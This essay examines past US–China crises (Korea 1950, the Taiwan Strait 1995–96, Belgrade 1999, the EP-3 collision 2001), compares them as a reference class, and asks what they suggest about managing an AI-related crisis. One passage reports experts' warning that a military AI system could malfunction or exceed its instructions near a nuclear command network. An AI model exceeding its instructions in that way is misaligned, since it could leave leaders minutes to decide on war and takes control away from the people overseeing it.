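# US–China crises from 1950 to 2022 and what they suggest about containing an AI-related crisis

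## What a reference class is, and which US–China crises are usually counted

The United States and the People's Republic of China have openly confronted each other several times since the People's Republic was founded in 1949. They fought a war in Korea, but their other confrontations stopped short of war. Scholars and officials study these episodes for guidance on the next confrontation, which may well involve artificial intelligence, such as a malfunctioning drone or an automated cyberattack.

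Three episodes recur in this literature: the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and the 2001 collision between a Chinese fighter and an EP-3, a US Navy reconnaissance aircraft. Four others can be added: China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954–55 and 1958, and the crisis that followed Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan as Speaker of the US House of Representatives.

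Four of the seven concerned Taiwan. When the Communists won the Chinese civil war, the defeated Nationalist government of the Republic of China withdrew to that island. It also kept some small islands close to the mainland, chiefly Jinmen (Quemoy) and Mazu (Matsu), known as the offshore islands. Each government claimed to be the only lawful government of China. Washington recognised the one in Taipei, Taiwan's capital, and had no diplomatic relations with Beijing until it switched recognition in 1979. It has since kept unofficial ties with Taiwan and sold it weapons. The People's Republic has never governed the island but claims it as Chinese territory. William Choong (2022), of the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, describes a deadlock in which Beijing wants peaceful unification but has never renounced force, while Washington opposes unilateral changes to the status quo and does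 not support Taiwan's independence.

### Reference classes and base rates

Suppose a homeowner hears that a storm is coming and wonders whether her basement will flood. She recalls that it stayed dry in the last three storms. Those storms are her reference class, the past cases she treats as similar enough to the new one to guide her expectations. The base rate is the share of those storms that flooded the basement, which here is zero.

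Her neighbour has lived on the street longer and remembers four more storms, one of which put a metre of water in every cellar. Including them makes the base rate one in seven. The homeowner replies that the city has replaced the drains since that flood, so the old storms shouldn't count. She may be right. They agree on what happened in each storm but disagree about which storms resemble the next one, and they can't settle that by counting.

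A second difficulty is the small number of cases, since three good outcomes in a row can occur even when the danger is serious. If every storm had a one-in-five chance of flooding the basement, the basement would still stay dry through three storms about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is roughly 0.51).

None of the three US–China crises that are usually counted led to fighting between the two countries, but Korea, one of the four added cases, did. Someone who knows only the usual three will therefore start by assuming that these confrontations end without fighting. One could object that the older cases may be a weaker guide today, since a good deal has changed between Washington and Beijing since 1950.

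### What counts as a crisis

Sorting the cases requires a definition of a crisis. *Managing Sino-American Crises* (Swaine, Zhang and Cohen, 2006) brought together Chinese and American scholars, officials and participants in past confrontations. In its introductory chapter, *Understanding the Historical Record*, Michael Swaine, an American specialist in Chinese security policy, writes that most American analyses define a political-military crisis by three features: it involves important interests, time is short, and the parties stand to gain or lose a great deal, with military conflict among the possible results.

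He then distinguishes full-blown crises from near crises, which affects any count. In a full-blown crisis, the parties know or believe that they face a threat of significant military conflict. In a near crisis, their interests clash and time is short, but there is no realistic prospect of such a conflict. A near crisis can still seriously damage relations and make a later full-blown crisis more likely. Most writers use "crisis" for both. This broad sense is convenient, and it covers confrontations in which the parties see a threat to important interests, limited time to respond, and a higher chance of military conflict or severe damage to relations.

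Swaine describes crisis management as an effort to reduce the danger of war while each side protects its own interests, without settling the underlying dispute. These aims conflict because a leader who signals resolve may provoke the other side to escalate, while one who signals accommodation may look weak and invite more pressure. Swaine lists eight principles for handling this dilemma, adapted from a summary by the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston. They include keeping direct channels open, pursuing limited aims, escalating slowly, and leaving the adversary a way to back down without humiliation. He also warns that these principles may be useless to a leader who wants to win the crisis, a caveat that advocates of such rules tend to omit.

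Six of the seven cases took place before the 2006 book appeared, and Swaine sorts them as follows.

| Case | Central event | US–China diplomatic relations | Swaine's sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950 | China's entry into the Korean War | No | Crisis together with large-scale war |
| Taiwan Strait, 1954–55 | Chinese shelling of the offshore islands | No | Full-blown crisis |
| Taiwan Strait, 1958 | Chinese bombardment of Jinmen | No | Full-blown crisis |
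| Taiwan Strait, 1995–96 | Chinese missile firings and exercises near Taiwan | Yes | Full-blown crisis |
| Belgrade, 1999 | US bombing of the Chinese embassy | Yes | Near crisis |
| EP-3, 2001 | Mid-air collision near Hainan Island | Yes | Near crisis |
| Taiwan, 2022 | Pelosi's visit and Chinese exercises | Yes | After the book |

Two of the three usual cases are near crises, which makes them weaker evidence about the odds of war. A confrontation with no realistic prospect of military conflict was likely to end peacefully anyway, so its outcome is a poor guide to confrontations that do have one. Swaine notes that many US officials apparently saw even the remaining case, 1995–96, as less than a crisis. Robert Suettinger, who wrote the book's chapter on American conduct in the Taiwan Strait, put "Crises" in quotation marks in his title, according to the Carnegie Endowment's table of contents.

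One weakness of Swaine's sorting is that he already knew the outcomes, and it is easier to say that war was never likely when it didn't happen. His two definitions also use different tests. A full-blown crisis is defined by what the parties believed and a near crisis by what was realistic, so an episode in which frightened leaders overestimated the danger could meet both definitions.

Specialists also disagree on how many cases there are. The 2006 book has chapters on the six pre-2022 cases and on the Vietnam War, during which US aircraft and Chinese fighters clashed unintentionally over Hainan Island in 1965. *Sino-American Crisis Management and the U.S.-Japan Alliance*, another essay by Swaine, opens with a list that omits Vietnam. In *Avoiding the Abyss*, Swaine (2024) counts nine major crises since 1949. A set of seven includes more cases than the usual three but is still incomplete.

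### Why the same three cases recur

The Chinese scholar Wu Xinbo gives the clearest defence of the short list in *Managing Crisis and Sustaining Peace between China and the United States* (2008), written while he was a fellow of the United States Institute of Peace. The study draws lessons from the crises of 1996, 1999 and 2001 and applies them to future clashes over Taiwan, Korea and the East China Sea. In 2022, Choong judged the handling of the Pelosi visit against lessons from the same three crises. Some selections are narrower. The book chapter *China's foreign policy crises after the Cold War* gives 1999 and 2001 as examples of major crises between the two countries, and an article on hotlines in the American online magazine War on the Rocks uses the same pair.

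Wu calls the Cold War cases less relevant because the two countries then confronted each other directly, each saw the other as a key antagonist, and the probability of military conflict was high. During the later crises, the two countries were both cooperating and competing.

Several changes support this view. Swaine describes a quasi-formal label that Beijing gives other powers, which influences the advice its leaders receive. Beijing labelled the United States a hostile power until at least the early 1970s, and later "neither friend nor foe". Mao Zedong, who led China until 1976, issued orders to military units himself and often treated a crisis as an opportunity, for instance to probe an adversary or rally support. His successors relied far more on ministries and advisers, and Swaine agrees with the Chinese scholars who regard their conduct in the crises of the 1990s as generally reactive,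 with limited demands. After 1979 the two countries also had embassies in each other's capitals, so ambassadors could deliver proposals in person, and much of the bargaining over the American crew in 2001 happened this way.

Access to participants probably matters too, though Wu does not give it as a reason. His footnotes cite his own interview with a senior officer of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and remarks by the man who was China's ambassador in Washington in 1996. In the 2006 book, Kurt Campbell, a Pentagon official at the time of the Belgrade bombing, co-wrote the chapter on the American response, and Dennis Blair, who commanded US forces in the Pacific in 2001, co-wrote one on the EP-3. By then, few people who took part in the decisions of 1950 or 1958 were available for interview. Swaine adds that studying how leaders' personalities shaped decisions remains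 very sensitive in China, even for the crises of the 1950s and 1960s. Much research on the older cases is still possible, and the same book has Chinese and American chapters on them.

Whether these are good reasons depends on how the cases will be used. Wu wanted to know how the two governments communicate, bargain and misread each other under modern conditions, and recent cases with witnesses willing to talk suit that purpose. They are a poor basis for judging how likely a crisis is to end in war, since Wu set the older cases aside partly because the probability of conflict in them was high. Excluding cases for that reason will make the reference class look safe even if US–China crises are dangerous.

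The other part, about the relationship, is sounder because it doesn't depend on how the crises went, but it is dated. Wu was writing in 2008 about countries that did not necessarily see each other as archenemies. Choong, writing in 2022, describes relations in freefall and a rivalry that had pushed aside the earlier talk of engagement. If the 1990s were a better guide than the 1950s because of a background of cooperation, that advantage shrinks as cooperation declines. Some of it remains, since the embassies are still open and there are now several crisis hotlines that didn't exist in 1958.

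Choong's paper lists four lessons from previous US–China crises: keep direct channels and send clear signals, limit one's objectives, preserve military flexibility and civilian control, and avoid locking oneself into positions of principle. These match the first four of Swaine's eight principles almost word for word, and Swaine presents those as rules that scholars had identified for political-military crises in general. So some of the advice that seems to rest on the three usual cases also rests on the study of other crises. It could still hold if the three cases are a poor sample, but they have also tested it less thoroughly than its presentation as lessons from US–China crises suggests.

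### Three kinds of AI-related crisis

Several writers on AI draw on US–Soviet history instead of these three crises. Christian Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, takes his models from American agreements with the Soviet Union, the hotline of 1963 and an accord of 1971 on nuclear accidents. Erica Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, also uses US–Soviet history to assess the US–China channel for warnings about AI incidents announced in September 2026. An article on unmanned forces in Breaking Defense (2024), an American defence news site, does use one of the three, the EP-3 collision, to argue that if a trained pilot can make a fatal mistake beside a foreign aircraft, a machine might too. The three crises bear on AI mainly through general advice on US–China crises, which officials facing an AI-related one would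 presumably consult.

An AI-related crisis is a US–China crisis that starts with an AI accident, an AI-enabled attack, or fear of the other side's AI progress. Melanie Sisson separates the first two in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a paper from a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. She writes that a military crisis involving AI can begin with a technical failure or with a government's decision to use a system in a provocative or dangerous way.

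In Ruhl's example of the accident, one of the thousands of autonomous systems that the United States intends to deploy malfunctions in the South China Sea or loses contact with the rest of its swarm, and the US military wants the PLA to know that nobody ordered what the machine is doing. An AI error can also bring the two countries close to an incident when people believe a bad report, even if no autonomous system acts. In spring 2026, according to a CNN report that the Chinese newspaper Global Times relayed in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air when a closer review revealed the mistake.

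An example of a deliberate AI-enabled attack would be a cyber operation in which one government orders an AI system to disable the other's military satellites. Such an attack is easy to distinguish from an accident in principle, but the targeted government may find it much harder to tell which has occurred. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports a warning from experts in both countries that interference with a nuclear command network could leave leaders only minutes to decide whether the other side had attacked, when the cause might be a system that had malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or fallen into a third party's hands.

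Sisson's scheme starts from something an AI system does, so it leaves out alarm at the other side's progress, which can arise without a malfunction or an attack. For example, a government might learn that its rival is months away from a system able to track all of the government's missile submarines, and threaten action unless the work stops. Sun Chenghao, who comments on Sisson's framework in the same publication, sees growing signs of an "intelligentized arms race" in which each side's pursuit of advantage undermines stability. Lonergan quotes President Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins". A leader who believes that has reason to treat a rival's breakthrough as a defeat even before anyone has used it.

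The three usual cases cover these possibilities unevenly. Washington said the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was a targeting error, and neither government had planned the 2001 aircraft collision, so both cases bear on accidents and on the difficulty of convincing the other side that something was an accident. The 1995–96 Taiwan Strait crisis centered on deliberate shows of force. None of the three began because a government feared that its rival was about to gain a lasting military advantage. The Korean War may come closest, since Swaine notes that Mao and his colleagues worried that the American intervention there was part of a broader effort to put pressure on China elsewhere.

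## The three usual cases: the Taiwan Strait in 1995–96, Belgrade in 1999 and the EP-3 in 2001

### The Taiwan Strait, 1995–96

In May 1995 President Bill Clinton agreed to give Lee Teng-hui, Taiwan's president, a visa to speak at Cornell University, where Lee had studied. No president of Taiwan had visited the United States since it switched recognition from Taipei to Beijing in 1979. Warren Christopher, the US secretary of state, had assured China's foreign minister, Qian Qichen, that Lee would not get a visa. But after a lobbying campaign that Taiwan's ruling party had financed through a research institute, Congress passed near-unanimous resolutions in favour of the visit, and Clinton gave way.

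In *Averting Escalation and Avoiding War*, Gunness and Saunders (2022) use documents and interviews with former American and Taiwanese officials to reconstruct what followed. They find broad agreement that the visa triggered the crisis but was not its underlying cause. Taiwan was becoming a democracy, interest in unification there was falling, and Beijing suspected that Washington had begun to favour independence. China's president, Jiang Zemin, was also politically weak and faced hardliners who wanted a tougher policy.

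Beijing recalled its ambassador, and in July the PLA fired six ballistic missiles into the sea north-east of Taiwan. China had announced the target area three days earlier but had not contacted Washington or Taipei directly. The Clinton administration responded mildly. In August Christopher handed Qian a letter from Clinton saying that US policy had not changed, and told him that future visits by Taiwanese leaders would be rare. Clinton and Jiang met in New York in October, and relations began to recover.

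China then turned its attention to Taiwan's elections. The PLA practised landings shortly before the legislative election in December. Lee's party barely kept its majority, and the US government again said little. Chinese leaders seem to have judged that the exercises had worked. In March 1996, two weeks before the presidential election, they tried again on a larger scale. On 8 March the PLA fired three missiles into waters less than 50 miles from two of Taiwan's ports.

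Liu Huaqiu, a Chinese vice foreign minister, was in Washington at the time. Over dinner, William Perry, the US defence secretary, warned him that military action against Taiwan would have "grave consequences". Liu replied that China did not intend to use force, but his hosts were unsure whether to believe him. Clinton had already heard a briefing in late February on military options, up to the possible use of nuclear weapons. On 9 March he ordered two aircraft carriers and their escorts to waters near Taiwan.

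Perry had first proposed sending the two carrier groups through the Taiwan Strait. As Wu recounts, General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, thought this needlessly provocative. Instead, one group took up a position east of Taiwan, while the other sailed slowly from the Persian Gulf and stayed near the Philippines. Washington told Beijing that the ships would keep out of the strait. Beijing gave a private assurance that the landing exercise would stay on a Chinese island. This mattered because there were rumours of an attack on one of the offshore islands.

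American officials also worked to restrain Taiwan. A Pentagon official told a visiting Taiwanese general not to fire the first shot. Clinton's deputy national security adviser secretly met Lee's envoy in New York, and the envoy agreed to delay Taiwan's exercises. China scaled back its last exercise because of bad weather. Lee won the election on 23 March with 54 per cent of the vote, and the PLA stood down.

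Participants and scholars disagree about whether the carriers changed Beijing's behaviour. Perry argued that Chinese leaders had not understood how seriously Washington took military threats to Taiwan and that the deployment corrected this misunderstanding. Wu objects that Perry expected the crisis to end peacefully and that the carriers therefore served more to display American power than to prevent a conflict.

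The timetable supports Wu, at least for the short run. The PLA fired a fourth missile on 13 March, three days after Washington announced the deployment, and began its landing exercise on 18 March. A defender of the deployment could answer that it prevented something worse, since Taiwanese analysts believed at one point that they had intelligence of a Chinese plan to seize Dongju, a small island near the mainland. But almost all American intelligence analysts thought Beijing was planning only a show of force, and if they were right, there was no attack for the carriers to deter.

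Perry has a better case about what Beijing learned. According to Gunness and Saunders, the PLA had apparently concluded that the US military was unlikely to respond to the March exercises. Afterwards Chinese leaders assumed that American forces would probably intervene in a war over Taiwan, so they raised military spending and invested heavily in weapons that would make intervention more dangerous. Sending the carriers therefore corrected a misjudgement, but in doing so gave China a reason to arm. Wu writes that the deployment sped up China's military modernisation, which implies that some of it would have happened anyway. The United States sold more arms to Taiwan and strengthened its security ties with Japan.

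### The embassy bombing in Belgrade, 1999

In the spring of 1999 NATO was bombing Yugoslavia over its treatment of ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. On the night of 7 May (8 May in Beijing), American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring at least 20 other people. American officials said the people who chose the target had mistaken the embassy for a Yugoslav military supply office.

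Chinese leaders met that morning and did not believe the bombing was an accident. They already distrusted Washington. China considered the air campaign illegitimate because NATO had not taken it to the UN Security Council, and in April Clinton had turned down the offer Premier Zhu Rongji brought to Washington to get China into the World Trade Organization. Paul Godwin, in a chapter for Scobell and Wortzel's *Chinese National Security Decisionmaking Under Stress* (2005), describes the dilemma this created for Jiang, who wanted to keep the trade, investment and technology that came with a working relationship but already faced critics who called him soft on the United States.

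Washington apologised early, but Beijing found the apologies inadequate. James Sasser, the US ambassador, contacted the foreign ministry on the first morning to apologise for a "terrible mistake". That evening the CIA director and the defence secretary issued a statement of deep regret, and Clinton, speaking briefly to reporters in Oklahoma, offered regrets and condolences. Wu explains that "regret" was too weak because an apology in Chinese is more formal and implies a willingness to take responsibility. Clinton also defended the air campaign in his remarks. Madeleine Albright, by then secretary of state, also defended it in a letter of apology that she took to the Chinese embassy herself. On 9 May Clinton wrote to Jiang with his apologies and tried to reach him on the presidential hotline, but the Chinese side declined to arrange the call.

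By then crowds were attacking American diplomatic buildings. The authorities had bused students to the US embassy in Beijing, partly to keep them from marching through the city and attracting others with grievances, such as laid-off workers. The size and violence of the protests surprised the leadership. Protesters threw rocks, paint bombs and a few petrol bombs over the embassy walls, and the staff began destroying sensitive documents in case the crowd broke in. In Chengdu, protesters burned the US consul general's residence. Vice President Hu Jintao appealed for order on television on 9 May. The police started admitting only groups with permits the next day, and the protests were over by 12 May.

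On 10 May the foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, gave Sasser four demands: an official public apology, a full investigation, prompt publication of the results and severe punishment for those responsible. Beijing also suspended high-level military contacts and talks on human rights. Clinton apologised in public that day. Later in the week the American missions in China lowered their flags, and Clinton signed a book of condolences at the White House. Jiang took his call on 14 May, six days after the bombing. Clinton promised a full investigation and an envoy who would bring the findings to Beijing. Chinese leaders rejected the American explanation but did not press for more, probably because they expected Washington to stick to it.

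Wu suggests that the Chinese reaction might have been very different if Clinton had promptly apologised and promised an investigation, punishment and compensation. This might well have shortened the crisis, but it probably wouldn't have prevented it, because an apology for an accident does little to satisfy people who are convinced the bombing was deliberate. The Chinese media also waited until 11 May to report the apologies from Clinton and Albright, so many of the protesters had probably not heard them.

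Relations took several months to repair, and the belief that the United States had bombed the embassy on purpose outlasted the settlement. Wu thinks that Beijing should have waited for evidence before blaming "rogue elements" in the American military and intelligence services. But when he reports that Chinese leaders judged the 2001 aircraft collision to be accidental, he adds in brackets that the embassy bombing was not. He published this in 2008, nine years after the bombing, which suggests that the American investigation had persuaded few people in China, including some who favoured better relations.

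### The EP-3 collision, 2001

From the second half of 2000, US reconnaissance aircraft flew four or five times a week about 50 miles off the Chinese coast. PLA officers had complained that the flights came too close, and American officials had protested twice that Chinese fighters were intercepting the aircraft dangerously. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese F-8 fighter collided with an EP-3 over the South China Sea. The fighter crashed and its pilot, Wang Wei, was never found. The damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing at a military airfield on Hainan Island, and China held its crew of 24. Beijing said the American aircraft had turned suddenly, while Godwin blames an error by the Chinese pilot. The two governments never agreed on the cause.

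Prueher, who had opposed sending carriers through the strait in 1996, was now the US ambassador in Beijing. In The Wire China's oral history *Eleven Days, Part I*, he recalls that the foreign ministry would not accept the embassy's calls. Another American diplomat similarly recalls in ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016) that the embassy asked for the earliest possible meeting and heard nothing. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that Prueher needed almost half a day to reach anyone at the ministry. The delay had ordinary causes. Most of the Chinese government shuts down on Sundays, and Wu adds that the leaders were out of Beijing planting trees and that officials needed time to find out what had happened and agree on a position.

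The silence looked more sinister in Washington. President George W. Bush had been in office for ten weeks, and the White House asked its analysts whether China was testing him. One participant recalls in The Wire China's *Eleven Days, Part II* that the analysts answered no. They thought an individual pilot had caused the collision, and that it put Jiang in "a terrible fix" because of the Belgrade bombing. According to Wu, Chinese leaders had also decided early on that the collision was an accident and that they should settle it quickly.

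The two governments escalated anyway. On 2 April Bush publicly complained about "the lack of a timely Chinese response" and warned that relations could suffer. The Pentagon ordered three destroyers returning from the Gulf to move closer to Hainan. Until then the Chinese foreign ministry and the US embassy had handled the matter, but now Jiang had to respond to Bush. On 3 April he demanded an apology and an end to American surveillance flights near China's coast. A foreign ministry spokesman quoted him as saying that the responsibility "fully lies with the American side" (PBS, 2001).

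Both governments then tried to calm the crisis. The White House withdrew the destroyers, turned down a proposal from Pacific Command to send a carrier group, and put the State Department in charge. Chinese officials, remembering 1999, told the media how to cover the story and forbade students to demonstrate. On 4 April Tang told Prueher that the crew could leave once the United States apologised. This separated the crew's release from the harder questions of the flights and the aircraft. The same day, Colin Powell, the secretary of state, expressed regret over the missing pilot.

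The remaining dispute was over wording. Beijing wanted an apology for the pilot's death and for the landing without permission. The American negotiators refused to apologise for anything about the collision, since that would have implied that the United States was at fault. Over four days of talks, their draft went from "regret" to "sorry" and then to "very sorry". In his letter of 11 April, *Amb. Prueher to Foreign Minister Tang (EP-3 Incident), 2001*, Ambassador Prueher asked Tang to tell the Chinese people and Wang's family that "we are very sorry for their loss". He also wrote that the United States was very sorry that the aircraft had entered Chinese airspace and landed without verbal clearance.

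In the letter, Washington left open who had caused the collision and noted that the full picture was still unclear. It could therefore say that it had expressed sympathy without admitting fault, while Beijing could tell its public that the Americans had said "very sorry" on both of the points it had raised. The crew flew out on 12 April, before the two sides had agreed on the return of the aircraft. Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, was angry at Beijing's behaviour and afterwards cut off most exchanges between the two militaries, so the two countries lost some of the contacts that might have helped with the next collision.

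### The standard advice

Anyone who reads about these three cases will come away with some practical advice: expect Beijing to reply late, don't treat its silence as hostility, leave the other side a way to back down, and choose words with care. Much of it matches the eight principles that Swaine adapted from Johnston in 2006. In brief, they are:

1. Keep direct channels open and send clear, specific signals. Several specific demands are better than a few vague ones, because the other side can accept some and refuse the rest.
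2. Pursue limited objectives, which lowers the stakes for both sides.
3. Keep military moves flexible and under civilian control, escalate slowly, and respond in kind. This gives each side time to interpret what the other has just done.
4. Avoid turning a conflict of interests into a public matter of principle, since a leader who does so will find it hard to compromise.
5. Show restraint, and let some provocations pass.
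6. Avoid ultimatums and threats to the adversary's core values, and let it back down without losing face.
7. Divide a large dispute into smaller ones that are easier to settle.
8. Think several moves ahead about unintended consequences.

The three cases include clear examples of these principles being followed. In 1996 the US kept its carriers out of the strait, which fits the advice on escalating slowly, and the Prueher letter is a good example of a way to back down. In 2001 Beijing began with several demands but in the end required only one of them to be met before it released the crew. However, both governments also broke the principles repeatedly. In 2001 Bush and Jiang made public demands of each other and the Pentagon moved warships towards Hainan, and in 1999 the Chinese authorities encouraged protests that they could not fully control. None of the three crises led to fighting, so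 they can't show whether the principles kept the peace or whether it would have held without them.

The Taiwan Strait case also shows a possible drawback of restraint. Washington responded mildly to the missiles of July 1995 and the exercises that autumn, much as the fifth principle recommends, and the PLA appears to have concluded that it could go further in March 1996. Accommodation can invite more pressure, which is one side of the dilemma Swaine describes. He also cites the political scientist Alexander George, who warned that a leader committed only to low-risk, accommodating strategies might keep the peace by sacrificing core interests.

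The most recent version of the advice is in the Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, a manual for American officials that is current to August 2026. It has 13 guidelines. Seven of them largely restate the eight principles, with the advice on limited objectives and on ultimatums combined into one. The other six tell officials to:

- watch for groupthink;
- answer the other side's messages promptly, without assuming that a failure to reply is hostile;
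- recognise that showing a desire for peace can conflict with showing a readiness to escalate;
- pay attention to how history and domestic politics affect the other side's view of events;
- remember that the military advantages of moving first tempt both sides to take risks;
- avoid assuming that the other side knows its own limits, or that either side has the stronger will.

The similarity between the two lists is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Swaine and Johnston were involved in both. They led the American side of the project behind the manual. The US Defense Intelligence Agency and the US Pacific Command paid for the project, which ran crisis simulations and dialogues with Chinese scholars, former officials and retired officers for more than 15 years. The institute also draws on research about other historical cases, including China's border clashes with India in the 1960s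 and its 2010 dispute with Japan over a fishing boat. Still, much of the evidence beyond the three usual cases comes from simulations. A retired diplomat playing a Chinese leader doesn't have to worry about a purge or an angry public, and may well be more cautious, or bolder, than a real leader would be.

### Why Beijing answers late

The manual's most useful addition is its explanation of Chinese silence. Evidence from simulations and past crises suggests that Chinese leaders will not respond until they have agreed on what caused the crisis, what line to take and what outcome they want. They begin by asking who is to blame, whether the event could plausibly be an accident, and how close it was to Chinese territory or to an important political date. According to the Quincy Institute, American leaders tend instead to see the silence as a hostile act or deliberate obstruction.

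The way the government works adds to the delay. Civilian and military agencies gather intelligence separately and share it poorly. Subordinates are reluctant to report bad news, especially if it might expose their own mistakes. According to Wu, the members of the Politburo Standing Committee, China's top leadership body, made the early decisions in 1999 and 2001 but could not easily gather in one place. He thinks the foreign ministry could still have met Prueher sooner in 2001, if only to tell him that the crew were safe, and given him the official position later. Such a holding reply would have had little downside for Beijing.

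This explanation fits 2001 better than 1999. According to Wu, the Chinese leadership decided at its first meeting after the bombing to set conditions for the United States, before Clinton asked for a call. Jiang's government seems to have refused the call because it was dissatisfied, not because it was still deciding what to think. Scobell and Wortzel report Godwin's less charitable view that China prolonged the negotiations in both crises to extract concessions, while taking care not to rupture relations.

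Separating the first hours from the following days makes these accounts easier to reconcile. Godwin's explanation is plausible for the bargaining over the words "very sorry", since by then Beijing knew what it wanted and was holding the crew. It is less plausible for the unanswered calls of 1 April, when Chinese officials were still trying to find out what had happened. Even the refusal in 1999 did not lead to an attack, and it ended within a week. The advice not to read silence as hostility is therefore reasonably sound for these two crises, as long as silence is not read as goodwill either.

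American presidents like to phone their counterparts in a crisis, but the Quincy Institute warns that if Washington proposes a call before Beijing has settled on its position, the Chinese president may feel obliged to take a rigid, accusing stand that he can't easily abandon later. Contact between ambassadors and ministries carries less of this risk, and it produced the settlement in 2001.

The delays may also be shorter now. The institute judges that decisions have probably become somewhat quicker and better coordinated under Xi Jinping, who has concentrated power. Chinese insiders say that civilian leaders are now likely to have live video of an incident, and that urgent intelligence can sometimes bypass the normal channels. But Xi's purges have given officials more reason to withhold bad news, and fewer of them may be willing to lead negotiations that could require concessions.

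## Korea, 1950: the warnings the United States did not believe

In the autumn of 1950 the Chinese government issued several warnings, unlike in 1999 and 2001, when American officials waited to hear from it. Most American officials concluded that it did not mean what it said. Chinese and American troops then fought each other for more than two and a half years.

### From June to November 1950

At the end of the Second World War the United States and the Soviet Union divided Korea at the 38th parallel. Kim Il-sung led a communist government in the north, and Syngman Rhee led an American-backed one in the south. On 25 June 1950 the North Korean army invaded the South. Kim had discussed the plan with Stalin and Mao, and both had agreed to it, according to CIA officer P. K. Rose's *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950* (2001).

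On 27 June President Harry Truman ordered the US Navy's Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait to keep the two Chinese governments from attacking each other. The PLA had been preparing to invade Taiwan, as Eliot Cohen points out in *The Chinese Intervention in Korea, 1950* (1988). Beijing therefore had a serious grievance before any American soldier came near China's border. On 30 June Truman committed ground troops to Korea. They fought under a United Nations command led by General Douglas MacArthur, who also ran the US Far East Command in Tokyo.

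China began to prepare while North Korea was still advancing. In early July Zhou Enlai, China's premier and foreign minister, called a meeting at which officials agreed to move the Fourth Field Army, the PLA's most experienced force, to the Korean border by the end of the month. American intelligence kept fairly good track of the build-up in Manchuria, the part of China north of Korea. Cohen reports that the Far East Command counted 116,000 regular troops there in July, 217,000 in early August and at least 415,000 by early November.

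On 15 September MacArthur landed troops at Inchon, far behind the North Korean lines, and the invasion collapsed. On 27 September Truman authorised him to cross the 38th parallel and destroy the North Korean army, as long as neither China nor the Soviet Union had intervened or seemed likely to. South Korean troops crossed on 1 October. The next morning the Hong Kong newspaper China Mail carried a speech in which Zhou said that China would not stand idle if imperialists invaded its neighbour (*S. Koreans Cross 38th Parallel*, 1950).

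That night Zhou summoned K. M. Panikkar, the Indian ambassador, to give him a warning for Washington. On 5 October, James Webb (1950) sent American diplomats a version of it in a circular, *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States* (FRUS). In this version, China would send troops if American forces crossed the parallel, but not if only South Koreans did. Webb dates the conversation to 3 October, while the Chinese text dates it to 2 October, probably because Zhou and Panikkar met so late at night.

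American troops crossed the 38th parallel on 7 October. A few days later the Chinese foreign ministry declared that the Chinese people "cannot stand idly by". The PLA then started to cross the Yalu, the river between China and Korea. Rose and Cohen date the first large crossings to 13 or 14 October, and *The Chinese Take a Hand*, a US Army history reproduced by Korean War Online, dates them to the 14th. Historians working from Chinese records generally prefer 19 October. That date fits better with the decision to intervene, which Mao's colleagues confirmed only on 13 October.

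On 25 October the Chinese attacked. They destroyed several South Korean regiments and, on 1–2 November, nearly annihilated an American battalion. Around 6 November they broke off and disappeared into the hills. MacArthur regrouped and on 24 November launched what he expected to be the last offensive of the war. His intelligence staff thought that between nine and twelve Chinese divisions stood in the way, or at most 100,000 men. There were 30 divisions, with about 300,000. They struck within days, and over the next two months UN forces retreated some 200 miles and lost Seoul. (Accounts date the Chinese attack anywhere from 24 to 27 November, probably in part because it began earlier in the west than in the east.)

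The fighting continued until the armistice of July 1953. The US Defense Department counts about 36,600 American military deaths in the theatre, about 33,700 of them in battle. Both figures include deaths from the months before China entered the war. The Chinese government puts Chinese deaths at about 198,000, while Western estimates run to 400,000 or more. Korean deaths, military and civilian, were far higher than American or Chinese deaths.

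### Why Washington discounted the warnings

Zhou's message reached Washington quickly, and the State Department cabled it to MacArthur at once. *(Mis)interpreting Threats* (Ovodenko 2007) examines officials' memos and telegrams and finds that their concern about China rose steadily from early September to mid-October. Truman arranged to meet MacArthur partly to ask him about China. Officials did not simply ignore the warning, but most held to their original conclusion.

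One difficulty was that every private warning arrived second-hand. On 29 September Alan Kirk, the US ambassador in Moscow, passed on a report that Chinese leaders had been moving towards intervention since mid-September (*The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Kirk) to the Secretary of State*, 1950). They believed that the United States wanted to carry the war into China and return Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader, to power. Kirk heard this from a British colleague, whose government had heard it from the Indians, who had heard it from Panikkar.

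The route was also slow. In the Chinese text of the October meeting, published by the Wilson Center as *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950), the ambassador told Zhou that American troops might cross the parallel within 12 hours, while his government would need 18 hours to receive his telegram and act on it. Zhou replied that this was the Americans' affair.

Zhou's words in that text are less specific than the version Webb circulated. He said that if American forces crossed the 38th parallel, China could not sit by and would take charge of the matter. He did not mention sending troops, and he did not promise to stay out if only South Koreans went north. The text may be incomplete, or Panikkar may have spelled out what he took Zhou to mean. Either way, the warning that reached American officials was clear, so they can't have dismissed it for being vague.

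Many in the State Department distrusted Panikkar, who brought the warning, and on 2 October the CIA told Truman that India was biased against American policy in Korea and that its warnings deserved little trust. Panikkar had also sounded less alarming two weeks earlier, when, according to Cohen, he reported that the Chinese knew American aircraft could destroy their cities but were reluctant to start civil defence preparations. An official who remembered that report could reasonably have wondered what had changed.

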